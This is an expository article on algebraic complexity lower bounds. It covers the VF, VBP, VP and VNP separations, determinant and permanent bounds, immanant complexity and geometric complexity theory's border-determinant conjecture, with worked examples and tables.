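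Each product divides the k points among t factors, where t is of order log k. Group the products by how they divide the points, and let R be the number of products in a group. The t factors in a group share an index with R values, and each factor supplies the connection ends at its own points. On a path, at least one connection leads out of each factor's set of points. The proof compares each group with the path sum using a measure that has adjustable parameters for each factor. Moving every factor's parameters a small distance δ from the origin, each in its best direction, lowers the group's measure by at least δ·t·log q in total, while the shared index adds at most a constant times δ·√(log t)·log R. Every group therefore has a smaller measure than the path sum unless log R is at least of order t·log q/√(log t). For a fixed k, the number of possible divisions is fixed, so the effect of adding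 the groups together becomes negligible as q grows.

General formulas first have to be split into parts of equal degree. This is more expensive than for circuits, because a formula has to copy its parts. It raises s to a fixed power and multiplies it by a factor of order (log s)^k. For a fixed k and large q, that factor is smaller than any positive power of q. A formula for the path sum therefore needs size at least

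q^(c·log k/√(log log k))

for some constant c > 0, once k is large and q is large enough for that k. The exponent has no upper limit as k grows, while branching programs need only q vertices per layer for every k. Hence VF ≠ VBP. Halving gives a formula of size k·q^(log k), so for fixed k the exponent is known up to a factor of order √(log log k).

### Branching programs on trees

Branching programs have a different weakness, which is that a program for a polynomial of degree k can be cut at any degree i. This is possible because the degree rises by at most one per edge along every path from source to sink. The cut gives the polynomial as a sum of products, at most one for each vertex, in which one factor has degree exactly i and the other exactly k − i. In the corresponding sum for a circuit, one factor of each product is only guaranteed to have a degree somewhere between k/3 and 2k/3.

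The difference matters on a complete binary tree. With 63 points, cutting one connection at the root separates 31 points from the other 32. Any set of exactly 21 points, a third of the total, has at least three connections leading out, and a set made of three separate subtrees of 7 points each has exactly three.

For larger trees the number of connections grows. Subtrees have 1, 3, 7, 15, … points, always one less than a power of two. If b connections lead out of a set, its size is a sum of at most b + 1 of these numbers, each with a plus or minus sign. It is therefore a signed sum of at most 2(b + 1) powers of two. Now take a tree with 4^m − 1 points. A third of them is

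1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(m−1),

and no signed sum of fewer than m powers of two gives this number. So b is at least m/2 − 1.

Zhou's inequality also holds for cuts of one exact size. With perpendicular directions for the connections, it shows that a branching program for the tree sum needs about q^√b vertices when q is large. For m = 202, b is at least 100, so the program needs about q^10 vertices, while a circuit needs only about 2q³ operations per point. Since √b grows without limit as m grows, VBP ≠ VP over every field.

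### Circuits on grids

The balanced-cut decomposition is enough for grids. Every balanced cut of an m×m grid crosses at least m connections, so circuits need about q^√m operations for large q. An inner point has q⁴ variables, the most of any point. A 400×400 grid therefore requires about q^20 operations, the fifth power of that number. Larger grids require higher powers, which proves VP ≠ VNP again.

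Grids are a poor choice for proving strong bounds because few edges cross some of their balanced cuts. Zhou notes that expanders, which are sparse graphs with many edges across every balanced cut, give the same growth rate as complete graphs.

The proven exponents of q are below the best known upper bounds in all three cases. The table omits constant factors in the exponents.

| Graph | Hard for | Exponent of q, lower bound | Exponent of q, upper bound | Separation |
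|---|---|---|---|---|
| path of k points | formulas | log k/√(log log k) | log k | VF ≠ VBP |
| binary tree of k points | branching programs | √(log k) | log k | VBP ≠ VP |
| m×m grid | circuits | √m | m | VP ≠ VNP |

All inclusions in the chain VF ⊆ VBP ⊆ VP ⊆ VNP are therefore strict.

### Does the determinant need superpolynomial formulas?

The determinant has no polynomial-size formulas over any field. It is complete for VBP, so such formulas would contradict VF ≠ VBP. It also follows that no polynomial-size branching program of constant width computes the determinant.

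The bound for paths also implies that, for any fixed power e, every formula for the n×n determinant has size greater than n^e for all large enough n. This is because the path sum with k points and q labels is a projection of a determinant with (k − 1)q + 1 rows, and k can be chosen large enough that the exponent in the bound exceeds e.

The upper bound is n^O(log n), far above any lower bound the path argument can give. The factor (log s)^k from splitting a formula by degree stops being negligible once k exceeds about log q/log log q. The exponent of the lower bound is at most of order log k, so this argument cannot make it grow faster than log log n. For n = 2^1,024, log log n is 10, while the exponent in the upper bound is about 2·log n = 2,048. It remains open whether the determinant has formulas much smaller than those from repeated halving.

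In 2004, Ran Raz proved a lower bound of n^Ω(log n) on the size of multilinear formulas, in which no variable is raised above the first power in any intermediate polynomial. Dawar and colleagues note that this kind of bound holds for both the permanent and the determinant. They take this as a sign that such results are more informative about the weakness of the restricted model than about the permanent. To separate formulas from branching programs, however, one needs to show that the determinant is hard for formulas.

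### The earlier records for formulas

In 1985 K. Kalorkoti proved that formulas for the n×n determinant and permanent need at least order n³ inputs. The proof treats the main diagonal entries as variables and all other entries as coefficients. The product of all diagonal entries except those in rows i and j then has the coefficient a(i,j)·a(j,i), up to sign. These n(n − 1)/2 coefficients share no entries, so they can vary independently.

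Suppose that ℓ inputs of the formula are diagonal entries. On each stretch between points where the paths from these inputs merge, the formula only multiplies an intermediate result by some α and adds some β. There are at most 2ℓ − 1 stretches, and their α's and β's determine all the coefficients, so 4ℓ must exceed n(n − 1)/2. The same argument works for each of the n diagonals that wrap around the matrix, which together contain every entry once. The formula therefore has more than n²(n − 1)/8 inputs. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, which has one million entries, that is about 125 million inputs.

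Smaller groups of variables can give stronger bounds for other polynomials. In a polynomial with N variables and degree at most 1 in each, a group of g variables has at most 2^g coefficients, of which at most N can vary independently. With groups of about log N variables, the method can give bounds up to N²/log N. For the permanent, where N = n², this limit is of order n⁴/log n. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a formula bound for the permanent that reaches this limit, as thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

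In 2020, Prerona Chatterjee, Mrinal Kumar, Adrian She and Ben Lee Volk had proved a bound slightly stronger than N²/log N for a different polynomial. They showed that the sum of all products of N/10 different variables needs formulas of size at least order N². A construction by Ben-Or matches this bound up to a constant factor.

### The earlier records for branching programs and circuits

The same four authors proved that a branching program for x₁^N + … + x_N^N needs at least on the order of N² vertices. The previous lower bound, of order N·log N, came from Baur and Strassen's result for circuits.

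The idea is easiest to see over the complex numbers for programs whose labels have no constant terms, a case that Kumar had settled earlier. Cutting such a program at a middle layer with w vertices expresses the polynomial as a sum of w products g·h, where all factors are zero at the origin. Wherever all 2w factors are zero, all first derivatives of the polynomial are zero too. If 2w were smaller than N, the factors would have common zeros other than the origin, because 2w equations can lower the dimension by at most 2w. But the derivatives are N·x₁^(N−1), …, N·x_N^(N−1), which are all zero only at the origin. So each of the N − 1 middle layers has at least N/2 vertices.

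For N = 100 this gives at least 4,950 vertices in the middle layers. A program with a separate path for each variable has 9,902 vertices in total, so a better proof for this polynomial could at most double the bound. In a general program, constant terms in the labels can mix different degrees within a layer. Chatterjee, Kumar, She and Volk showed that a small program can be trimmed until it nearly has the restricted form, and that the errors this introduces do not affect the argument.

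For general circuits, Baur and Strassen's bound, of order t·log t for t variables, was still the record two weeks before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) states. The theorem of 24 November on matrix multiplication also improves this for the determinant. Apply Baur and Strassen's theorem on first derivatives to a circuit for the determinant, and evaluate the derivatives at the 3n×3n matrix

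```
| I  A  0 |
| 0  I  B |
| 0  0  I |
```

where A and B are n×n matrices and I is the identity. The determinant is 1, so its derivatives are the entries of the inverse matrix, and the top right block of the inverse is the product AB. Determinant circuits must therefore grow at least as fast as n^(9/4). In terms of the t = n² variables, this is t^(9/8), which exceeds t·log t for large t.

### The gaps that remain

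For the determinant, only formulas have a gap between a polynomial lower bound and a quasi-polynomial upper bound on size. Circuits need at least order n^(9/4) operations. Berkowitz's algorithm uses about n⁴, and faster division-free methods reduce the exponent to below 2.7. Branching programs need at least n + 1 vertices, because the determinant has degree n, and about n³/2 are enough.

The gaps between the known upper and lower bounds are much larger for the permanent. In all three models, the best known lower bound is 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²), while the known upper bounds, from Ryser's formula and Grenet's graph, are exponential. A formula lower bound above n^(c·log n) for every constant c would give a second proof that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits, because any such circuit could be converted into a formula of size n^(c·log n) for some c.

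## Which other polynomials are now known to be hard?

Every polynomial that has the permanent as a projection is at least as hard to compute as the permanent. Clique polynomials illustrate how much of the November bounds still holds after such a projection.

The k-clique polynomial on N vertices has one variable for each vertex and one for each pair of vertices. It is the sum, over all sets of k vertices, of the product of the variables for every vertex and pair in the set. If the vertex variables are 1 and the pair variables are 1 for the edges of a graph and 0 otherwise, the polynomial equals the number of k-cliques in the graph, which are sets of k vertices that are all joined to one another.

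To obtain the n×n permanent, we use one vertex for each matrix entry, so N = n² and k = n. We set each vertex variable to its matrix entry, and each pair variable to 1 if the two entries lie in different rows and different columns and to 0 otherwise. A set of n vertices then contributes only if it contains exactly one entry from every row and column. For a 3×3 matrix, six of the 84 sets of three vertices contribute, and they give the six products of the permanent.

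Let a be the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound of 24 November for the permanent. Since log n is half of log N, the clique polynomial with k = √N needs at least

2^((a/4)·(log N)²/(log log N)²)

operations. In general, if the n×n permanent is a projection of the member of order n^c of another family, the constant a shrinks by a factor of c² and the form of the bound stays the same. In Anthropic's bound the factor is c^(4/3).

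This argument fails in characteristic 2, where the permanent is easy. In that case, one can use a graph with n³ vertices, one for each step number t and each pair of towns i and j that step t might connect. If the pair variables are chosen to exclude any two steps that cannot belong to the same round trip, the n-clique polynomial becomes the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. Clique polynomials are therefore hard over every field.

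Some completeness proofs use c-reductions instead of projections. In a c-reduction, a circuit for the permanent may call the other polynomial many times, with each call counting as one operation. If the circuit uses at most n^b operations, the other polynomial needs circuits of size at least roughly the permanent's lower bound divided by n^b. The permanent's bound is superpolynomial, so dividing by n^b changes only the constant in the exponent.

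### Homomorphisms, walks and satisfying assignments

Dawar and colleagues define the homomorphism polynomial of a pattern graph F, for a target with N vertices, as the sum, over all maps h from the vertices of F to those of the target, of the product of x(h(u),h(v)) over the edges uv of F. In one hard example, F has n vertices, each with a loop and an edge to every later vertex, and the target's vertices are the n² entries of a matrix. The variable for the loop at an entry is set to that entry's value. The variable for an edge between two entries is 1 if the second lies in a lower row and a different column, and 0 otherwise. A map can then contribute a nonzero product only if it sends the n vertices of F to rows 1, …, n in order, all in different columns, so the sum is again the permanent.

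One can also fix the target graph H and sum over all n-vertex graphs that have a homomorphism to H. Nicolas de Rugy-Altherre proved in 2012 that these polynomials are VNP-complete if H has an edge and no loop, and that constant-depth circuits can compute them otherwise.

*Kronecker products and iterated matrix multiplication* (Ikenmeyer, 2026) introduces a complete family called the hypercomputant. It is defined using two walks of d steps through n states, with each step of the first walk paired with a step of the second in any order. Each possible pair of steps has its own variable. The hypercomputant multiplies the variables for the d pairs and sums these products over all walks and pairings. When n = 1, only the pairing can vary, and the polynomial is the d×d permanent. When n = d, it also contains the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, so it is hard in characteristic 2 as well.

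The hypercomputant is the Kronecker product of a matrix-product polynomial with itself. Ikenmeyer observes that the same operation turns the determinant into Cayley's first hyperdeterminant, a version of the determinant for arrays with more than two indices. For four indices it is

Σ sgn(ρ)·sgn(σ)·sgn(τ) · (product over all i of x(i, ρ(i), σ(i), τ(i))),

summed over all permutations ρ, σ and τ. Now set x(i,j,k,l) to a(i,j) if k = i and l = j, and to 0 otherwise. This forces σ to be the identity and τ to equal ρ, so the sign of each product is sgn(ρ)² = 1 and the hyperdeterminant becomes the permanent. The determinant thus has small circuits for two indices, but not for four outside characteristic 2.

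*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* gives another general-purpose family, whose N-th member has 10N + 1 variables. For any 3-SAT formula with N variables, fixing all but N of the member's variables gives the polynomial that lists the formula's satisfying assignments. Such a formula can describe the n × n permutation matrices with about 2n² variables, half for the matrix entries and half for checking that no row is empty.

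| Family | Where the n×n permanent appears | Source of the hardness proof |
|---|---|---|
| clique polynomials | n² vertices, cliques of size n | substitution above |
| homomorphism polynomials | n-vertex pattern, n² target vertices | substitution above |
| hypercomputant | n steps, one state | Ikenmeyer |
| four-index hyperdeterminant | order n | substitution above |
| universal 3-SAT polynomial | about 2n² formula variables | *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* |

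### Immanants

The determinant and the permanent are the extreme cases of a larger group of polynomials called immanants. They all have the form

Imm(A) = Σ χ(σ) · a(1,σ(1)) · … · a(n,σ(n)),

where χ is an irreducible character of the symmetric group, the group of all permutations of 1, …, n. To define a character, represent each permutation by a matrix so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices. The character assigns to each permutation the trace of its matrix, and it is irreducible if the representation cannot be split into smaller ones.

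For n = 3 there are three irreducible characters. One is always 1 and gives the permanent, and another is the sign and gives the determinant. The third is the trace of the symmetry of an equilateral triangle that permutes its corners in the same way. This trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by 120 degrees. For the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), the three characters give the six products the following coefficients.

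| Products | Determinant | Third immanant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| aei | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| afh, bdi, ceg | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| bfg, cdh | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The third immanant is therefore 2aei − bfg − cdh. For the matrix with entries 1 to 9 it equals 90 − 84 − 96 = −90, compared with 0 for the determinant and 450 for the permanent.

In general, the irreducible characters correspond to the partitions of n, the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers. Each number in the sum becomes a row of boxes, with the longest row at the top. The determinant corresponds to a single column, the permanent to a single row, and the third immanant above to the partition 2 + 1. Let b be the number of boxes to the right of the first column. Then b is 0 for the determinant, 1 for the third immanant, and n − 1 for the permanent.

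A small b makes the immanant easy. This is simplest to see for hooks, which have one row of b + 1 boxes and otherwise only rows of one box. Let P(j) be the sum, over all sets S of j row numbers, of the permanent of the submatrix with rows and columns in S times the determinant of the submatrix with the remaining rows and columns. The hook's immanant is

P(b) − P(b−1) + P(b−2) − … ± P(0).

For n = 3 and b = 1 this is a(ei − fh) + e(ai − cg) + i(ae − bd) − det(A), which simplifies to 2aei − bfg − cdh. There are at most n^b sets of b rows, and the permanents are small, so the circuit has size n^O(b).

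### Curticapean's dichotomy

Curticapean (2021), in *A full complexity dichotomy for immanant families*, showed that b decides the matter for every family of partitions, not just for hooks. The theorem assumes only that the family is reasonably dense, with a partition of size proportional to n for every n. It distinguishes three cases:

- If b stays bounded, the immanants are in VP.
- If b grows at least like a fixed positive power of n, they are VNP-complete under c-reductions.
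- If b grows without limit but more slowly, they are not in VP unless two further classes, VFPT and VW[1], are equal.

The proof removes dominoes, pairs of adjacent boxes, from the edge of the diagram until only a staircase with rows of w, w−1, …, 1 boxes is left. The character of a staircase is zero on every permutation that has a cycle of even length. The partition 2 + 1 is a staircase, which is why the products afh, bdi and ceg vanish above. Curticapean proves that every diagram has either a large staircase or many suitable pairs of dominoes. In both cases a circuit can use the immanant to count the sets of k edges in a graph that share no endpoints, for k up to a constant times b. If b grows like a power of n, this is enough to compute permanents.

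VP ≠ VNP makes the second case an unconditional lower bound. The bound covers staircases, whose complexity had been open, and the partitions with a large difference between consecutive rows that Jean-Luc and Ranee Brylinski had treated in *Complexity and Completeness of Immanants* (2003).

The third case needs more than VP ≠ VNP, because it concerns families with a second index k. Such a family is in VFPT if it has circuits of size φ(k)·n^α, where φ is any function and the exponent α is the same for all k. The class VW[1] contains sums over all ways of choosing k out of polynomially many items, where a simple circuit checks each choice. Markus Bläser and Christian Engels proved in 2019 that clique polynomials are complete for VW[1]. In June 2026 Ikenmeyer still counted VFPT ≠ VW[1] among the conjectures very far from a proof.

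The lower bound for state sums on complete graphs now implies that VFPT ≠ VW[1] over every field. State sums with k points are in VW[1] by the same argument that Ikenmeyer uses for the hypercomputant, because one can check pair by pair whether k variables belong to different points and agree on their shared labels. But Zhou proved that circuits for these sums need an exponent of order √k, so no single α works for all k. This separation makes the third case unconditional too. Over the complex numbers, a family of immanants that meets the density condition is in VP exactly when b is bounded. The separation also shows that for every α there is a fixed k for which the k-clique polynomials don't have circuits of size O(n^α).

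Curticapean also proves a version for ordinary algorithms, which still depends on unproved hypotheses. When b grows slowly, the hypothesis is that no algorithm counts k-cliques in time φ(k)·n^α. When b grows like a power of n, the immanants are hard for the counting class #P, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in #P does.

### Rectangles with two rows or two columns

Dong, Wu and Gao (2026) prove in *Solution to an open problem on the computational complexity of immanant* that, in characteristic zero, immanants of rectangles with two columns are VNP-complete under projections. This answers a question of Bürgisser that the dichotomy left open because it uses c-reductions. They also prove that immanants of rectangles with two rows are complete.

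The construction for two rows is very short. To get the n×n permanent, put A and a constant n×n matrix into the diagonal blocks of a 2n×2n matrix. The constant matrix has 1/n! throughout its first row and 1 everywhere else. For n = 2 the result is

```
| a  b   0    0  |
| c  d   0    0  |
| 0  0  1/2  1/2 |
| 0  0   1    1  |
```

Only four permutations avoid the zero entries. The character for two rows of two boxes is 2 on the identity, 0 on a single swap, and 2 on two separate swaps. The immanant is therefore 2·ad·½ + 2·bc·½ = ad + bc, the permanent of A. For larger n, the constant block cancels every character of the first block except the one that is always 1.

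For two columns, the construction starts from a related sum in which each permutation has weight (−2)ᶜ, where c is its number of cycles. It replaces each matrix entry with a six-vertex graph whose weights make it contribute a factor of 1 when unused and 0 when only partly used. Every surviving choice then has the same weight, and the total is (−2)ⁿ·per(A). A constant block turns this sum into the immanant. For the 10×10 permanent, the construction needs a matrix of order 6,762, compared with 20 for two rows. The order grows like n², so the constant in the lower bound drops to a quarter, as for cliques.

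### Between VP and the complete families

Bürgisser proved in 1999 that if VP ≠ VNP, then VNP contains families of polynomials that are neither in VP nor VNP-complete, the algebraic counterpart of Richard Ladner's 1975 theorem about P and NP. More generally, under the same assumption, any countable partial order occurs among the degrees of difficulty within VNP. Because VP ≠ VNP has now been proved, both results hold unconditionally.

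The November bounds also make it easy to write down an intermediate family outside characteristic 2. The family is the permanent at orders 2, 16, 2^65,536 and so on, where each order m is followed by 2^(2^m), and zero at all other orders. It is not in VP because the bounds hold for every large n, including those in this sequence.

The gaps prevent this family from being complete. For example, the permanent of order 65,536 is not a projection of the 16×16 permanent, which has degree only 16. The next nonzero member has order 2^65,536, which is 65,536 to the power 4,096. Later gaps require ever higher powers, so no polynomial increase in order is enough. Bürgisser had to place the gaps more carefully because VP ≠ VNP alone guarantees only that the permanent is hard at infinitely many orders.

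Bürgisser proposed a more natural example, the cut enumerator over a finite field with q elements. It sums, over all ways of dividing n points into two sides, the product of x(i,j)^(q−1) over the pairs that the division separates. In this field, x^(q−1) is 0 if x = 0 and 1 otherwise, so the value of the polynomial is the number of divisions that separate no pair with x(i,j) = 0, which one can find by counting the connected components of a graph. As a formal polynomial, however, the cut enumerator also encodes the number of cuts of each size, which is hard to compute.

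Both halves of Bürgisser's proof assume that counting solutions modulo the field's characteristic has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. VP ≠ VNP does not replace this assumption. Meena Mahajan and Nitin Saurabh later added families based on satisfiability, vertex covers and cliques, under the same kind of assumption.

Over the complex numbers, the immanants of hooks with b = ⌈√(log n)⌉ are an unconditional example of a family in VNP that is neither in VP nor VNP-complete. Bürgisser showed that all immanant families of polynomial size are in VNP, and this one is not in VP because b grows without limit. It has circuits of size n^O(√(log n)), or 2^O((log n)^(3/2)). If it were VNP-complete, the permanent would also have circuits of this size, up to a constant in the exponent, but OpenAI's bound of 24 November rules that out.

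The argument no longer works when b = log n. The immanants for this b are also outside VP, but they have circuits of size n^O(log n), just above the best lower bound for the permanent. If they are VNP-complete, the permanent also has circuits of quasi-polynomial size.

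## Do the proofs settle the conjecture behind geometric complexity theory?

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began geometric complexity theory in 2001 as a program for proving lower bounds with algebraic geometry and representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. Lance Fortnow recounts on Computational Complexity that the program was aimed at P versus NP but first concentrated on separating the permanent from the determinant. Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture about this separation is stronger than the determinant form of Valiant's conjecture because it also excludes small determinants that only approach the permanent in a limit. Their conjecture follows from the November 2026 bounds for border complexity, but would not have followed from the bounds for exact computation alone.

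### The padded permanent

An m×m determinant has degree m, while the n×n permanent has degree n, which is usually much smaller. To compare polynomials of the same degree, Mulmuley and Sohoni multiply the permanent by a power of an extra variable ℓ. The product, ℓ^(m−n)·per(X), is called the padded permanent.

Grenet's 7×7 matrix for the 3×3 permanent shows where the padding comes from. Each of the six nonzero products in its determinant consists of three variables and four 1s. If we replace every 1 in the matrix with ℓ, the determinant becomes ℓ⁴·per(X) and no constants other than 0 remain, so a linear substitution for the 49 variables of the 7×7 determinant produces the padded permanent. The same method works for any matrix with affine entries if we replace each constant c with cℓ.

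The orbit of the m×m determinant is the set of all polynomials obtained from it by invertible linear changes of its m² variables, and the orbit closure also includes the limits of those polynomials. The substitution in the example is not invertible, because it replaces 49 variables with expressions in only ten. But adding ε times the identity makes it invertible for all small nonzero ε, so the padded permanent is a limit of polynomials in the orbit and therefore lies in the orbit closure.

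The padded permanent thus lies in the orbit closure if the permanent is an m×m determinant with affine entries or a limit of such determinants. Conversely, if the padded permanent lies in the orbit closure, setting ℓ = 1 shows that the permanent is such a limit. The border determinantal complexity of the permanent is the smallest m for which this holds. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that it grows faster than every polynomial in n.

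### A limit of 3×3 determinants that needs at least five rows

Sheshadri illustrates the difference between limits and exact determinants with a cubic polynomial in nine variables. Three of the variables form a vector x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), and the other six are the entries of a symmetric 3×3 matrix S. The polynomial is f = xᵀSx, the sum of s(i,j)·x(i)·x(j) over all i and j. Let A be the matrix

```
|  0   −x₃   x₂ |
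|  x₃   0   −x₁ |
| −x₂   x₁   0  |
```

For every number t,

det(A + tS) = t·f + t³·det(S).

Dividing the first row of A + tS by t gives a 3×3 matrix with determinant f + t²·det(S), which approaches f as t goes to 0. Every 3×3 matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, like A, so for t ≠ 0 the construction is an invertible linear change of the nine variables. So f lies in the orbit closure of the 3×3 determinant.

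However, no 3×3 matrix with affine entries has determinant f. If one did, the linear parts of its nine entries would have to be independent, because no linear change of variables can express f in fewer than nine variables. Then f would be the 3×3 determinant in other coordinates. This is impossible because the singular points of f, where x = 0, form a set of dimension 6, while those of the determinant, the matrices of rank at most 1, form a set of dimension 5.

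Sheshadri proves that an exact representation needs at least five rows. Suppose an m×m matrix M with affine entries has determinant f. Wherever f = 0, the matrix of cofactors has the form uvᵀ, with Mu = 0 and vᵀM = 0, and Sheshadri shows that one can choose u and v with polynomial entries. If every entry of u had degree at most 1, the entries of Mu would have degree at most 2. Since they are multiples of the cubic f, they would be zero everywhere, which is impossible because M is invertible wherever f ≠ 0. So u has an entry of degree at least 2, and so does v, which gives a cofactor of degree at least 4. The cofactors of an m×m matrix with affine entries have degree at most m − 1, so m ≥ 5.

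For the upper bound, a branching program with eight vertices can multiply the row x, the matrix S and the column x, which gives a 7×7 determinant. The exact value is therefore 5, 6 or 7, compared with 3 in the limit.

For every n ≥ 10, Sheshadri constructs a polynomial of degree n that is a limit of n×n determinants, but writing it exactly as a determinant takes at least 2n − 1 rows. The difference between the two sizes can therefore grow with n. Whether it can grow faster than linearly is open. No general proof rules out polynomials that need determinants of superpolynomial size to be written exactly but only polynomial size in the limit.

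One can sometimes turn a limit into an exact computation by combining several values of t. In the example, det(A + S) = f + det(S) and det(A + 2S) = 2f + 8·det(S), so

f = (8·det(A + S) − det(A + 2S))/6.

Two determinants are enough here because only one unwanted power of t has to cancel. A small circuit can involve far more powers of t, and the general bounds on their number are exponential in the circuit's size. Those bounds allow this conversion to produce an exponentially larger circuit, so it can't extend a superpolynomial lower bound from exact computation to limits.

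### Obstructions

One can prove that a polynomial lies outside an orbit closure by finding an equation in the coefficients that holds throughout the closure but fails for that polynomial. For example, every polynomial in the orbit of x² is a square, (px + qy)². Written as ax² + bxy + cy², it satisfies b² − 4ac = 0, and so do limits of such squares. For xy, b² − 4ac = 1, so xy is not in the orbit closure of x².

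For determinants, a direct search for equations soon becomes hopeless, because a polynomial of degree m in m² variables has 165 coefficients for m = 3 and 202,927,725 for m = 7. Mulmuley and Sohoni proposed using symmetry instead. A linear change of variables also transforms the functions of the coefficients. The functions of any fixed degree split into irreducible representations, which cannot be split further. Partitions label the types of these representations, just as they label the characters that define immanants.

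In the quadratic example, the functions of degree 2 in a, b and c form a six-dimensional space, spanned by a², b², c², ab, ac and bc. This space splits into a piece of dimension 5 and a piece of dimension 1, which consists of the multiples of b² − 4ac. Only the second piece vanishes on the orbit closure of x². Neither piece vanishes on the orbit closure of xy, because it contains every quadratic polynomial in x and y.

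If xy were in the orbit closure of x², then the whole orbit closure of xy would be too, and any piece that is nonzero on the orbit closure of xy would also be nonzero on that of x². The one-dimensional piece is nonzero on the first but zero on the second, so xy is not in the orbit closure of x². This piece is an occurrence obstruction, a type of representation that occurs for a polynomial but not for the orbit closure being tested for containing it.

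In higher degrees, the same type can occur several times, and its multiplicity is the number of surviving copies. If the padded permanent were in the orbit closure of the m×m determinant, no type could have a higher multiplicity for the padded permanent than for the determinant. A type that does have a higher multiplicity for the padded permanent is called a multiplicity obstruction. An occurrence obstruction is a multiplicity obstruction whose multiplicity for the determinant is zero.

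This approach looked promising because symmetries determine both polynomials. Up to a constant factor, the permanent is the only polynomial of degree n in the entries of an n×n matrix that stays the same when one permutes the rows or columns, or multiplies them by numbers whose product is 1. The scaling rules out every term except products of one entry from each row and column, and the permutations force those products to have equal coefficients. The determinant is also determined by its symmetries, which form a much larger group. The determinant's symmetries give upper bounds on its multiplicities, so one could hope to find an obstruction without writing down an equation in hundreds of millions of coefficients. One would still need a lower bound on a multiplicity for the padded permanent.

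### What the theorem of 2016 rules out

In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that occurrence obstructions, which Mulmuley and Sohoni had expected to be enough, cannot prove a superpolynomial lower bound on border determinantal complexity. If m is at least n^25, every type that occurs for the padded n×n permanent also occurs for the m×m determinant, so occurrence obstructions cannot prove a lower bound above n^25.

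The padding is partly responsible. A type that occurs among the functions of degree d has a partition with md boxes. For the padded permanent, the factor ℓ^(m−n) forces at least d(m − n) of these boxes into the first row. With n = 10 and m = 1,000, the first row has at least 99% of the boxes. The orbit closure of a large determinant contains many other padded polynomials, including padded sums of powers, which together make these partitions occur for the determinant as well.

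Replacing the determinant with a product of n matrices whose entries are linear avoids padding, since this product already has degree n. Klim Efremenko and colleagues had shown that shifted partial derivatives, a rank method for proving lower bounds, cannot separate the padded permanent from the determinant. Mulmuley asked whether removing the padding would help, and Gesmundo and Landsberg (2019) used such matrix products to prove that it does not.

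Gesmundo, Ikenmeyer and Panova had found a similar limit for occurrence obstructions in 2017. They compared the permanent with the trace of the n-th power of a matrix, which also needs no padding. In this setting, occurrence obstructions found from symmetries alone cannot prove even a superlinear bound.

The 2016 theorem does not rule out multiplicity obstructions, because a type can occur for both polynomials but more often for the permanent. Multiplicity obstructions can also be strictly more powerful than occurrence obstructions. In 2019 Julian Dörfler, Ikenmeyer and Panova proved this for some cases of separating products of linear expressions from limits of short sums of powers, where multiplicity obstructions exist but occurrence obstructions do not.

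### From small circuits to the orbit closure

The best border bounds before November 2026 were polynomial. Sheshadri notes that the cubic bound in OpenAI's September preprint also holds for limits of determinants. *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic* (2026) gives cubic bounds over additional fields. These bounds do not rule out a determinant with n⁴ rows.

Anthropic's theorem, as Aaronson and Fortnow state it, concerns exact circuits. The two OpenAI papers of 23 and 24 November and Zhou's paper also prove bounds on border complexity. Zhou uses a version called degree-component border size, in which terms of other degrees may grow without limit as the wanted part converges.

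For example, (1 + x₁)·(1 + x₂)·…·(1 + x₁₀) takes 19 operations. Its degree-5 part is the sum of all 252 products of five different variables, so this sum has degree-component border size at most 19. A lower bound on this measure also applies to ordinary border complexity and to exact circuits.

Zhou's lower bound also applies to limits because each step of the proof does. A matrix has rank at most R when the determinants of all its (R + 1) × (R + 1) submatrices are zero. These conditions are polynomial equations, so they still hold in a limit. But a limit of sums of low-rank terms may not itself be such a sum. For example, x²y is a limit of sums of two cubes but is not a sum of two cubes. Zhou therefore proves the price inequality for all limits of these sums as well as the sums themselves. The state sum violates the inequality when the circuit is too small, so small circuits cannot compute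 it even as a limit.

Zhou states this bound for state sums, and it extends to the permanent by completeness. Suppose the n×n permanent has degree-component border size s. Splitting each circuit's intermediate results by degree removes the unwanted terms and multiplies the size by at most about (n+1)². The new circuits' outputs then approach the permanent itself. Outside characteristic 2, each state sum is a projection of an n×n permanent, with n polynomial in the number of variables N. Applying the substitution that defines this projection to the new circuits makes their outputs approach the state sum.

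The splitting has to come before the substitution, because replacing variables with constants lowers the degree of some terms and could move an unwanted term into the degree that matters.

The state sum thus has border size at most of order s·n². Zhou's bound is superpolynomial, so s must be too. Since log n and log N differ by at most a constant factor, the result is

s ≥ 2^Ω((log n)^(3/2)/(log log n)^(1/4)).

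According to Zhou, OpenAI proved the bound of 24 November directly for the degree-component border size of the permanent, so no completeness argument is needed.

Now suppose that the padded permanent lies in the orbit closure of the m×m determinant. Setting ℓ = 1 gives a sequence of m×m matrices with affine entries whose determinants approach the permanent. As in the exact case, each of these determinants has a circuit with at most C·m⁴ operations, with the same constant C for the whole sequence. The permanent therefore has border size at most C·m⁴, and OpenAI's bound of 24 November gives

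m ≥ 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²).

Mulmuley and Sohoni stated their conjecture over the complex numbers, where Zhou's algebraic notion of a limit agrees with the usual one for the sets involved. So for every polynomial bound on m, the padded permanent lies outside the orbit closure once n is large enough, which proves the conjecture. Aaronson and Fortnow, both writing on 24 November, mention only the consequence for exact determinants.

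The table lists what each border bound implies for the size m of determinants that approach the permanent.

| Source of the border bound | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|
| Landsberg, Manivel and Ressayre | n²/2 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | order n³ |
| OpenAI, 23 November | 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)) |
| Zhou, through completeness | 2^Ω((log n)^(3/2)/(log log n)^(1/4)) |
| OpenAI, 24 November | 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²) |

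Whether limits of determinants of quasi-polynomial size can reach the permanent remains open, as it does for exact determinants.

### Equations without obstructions

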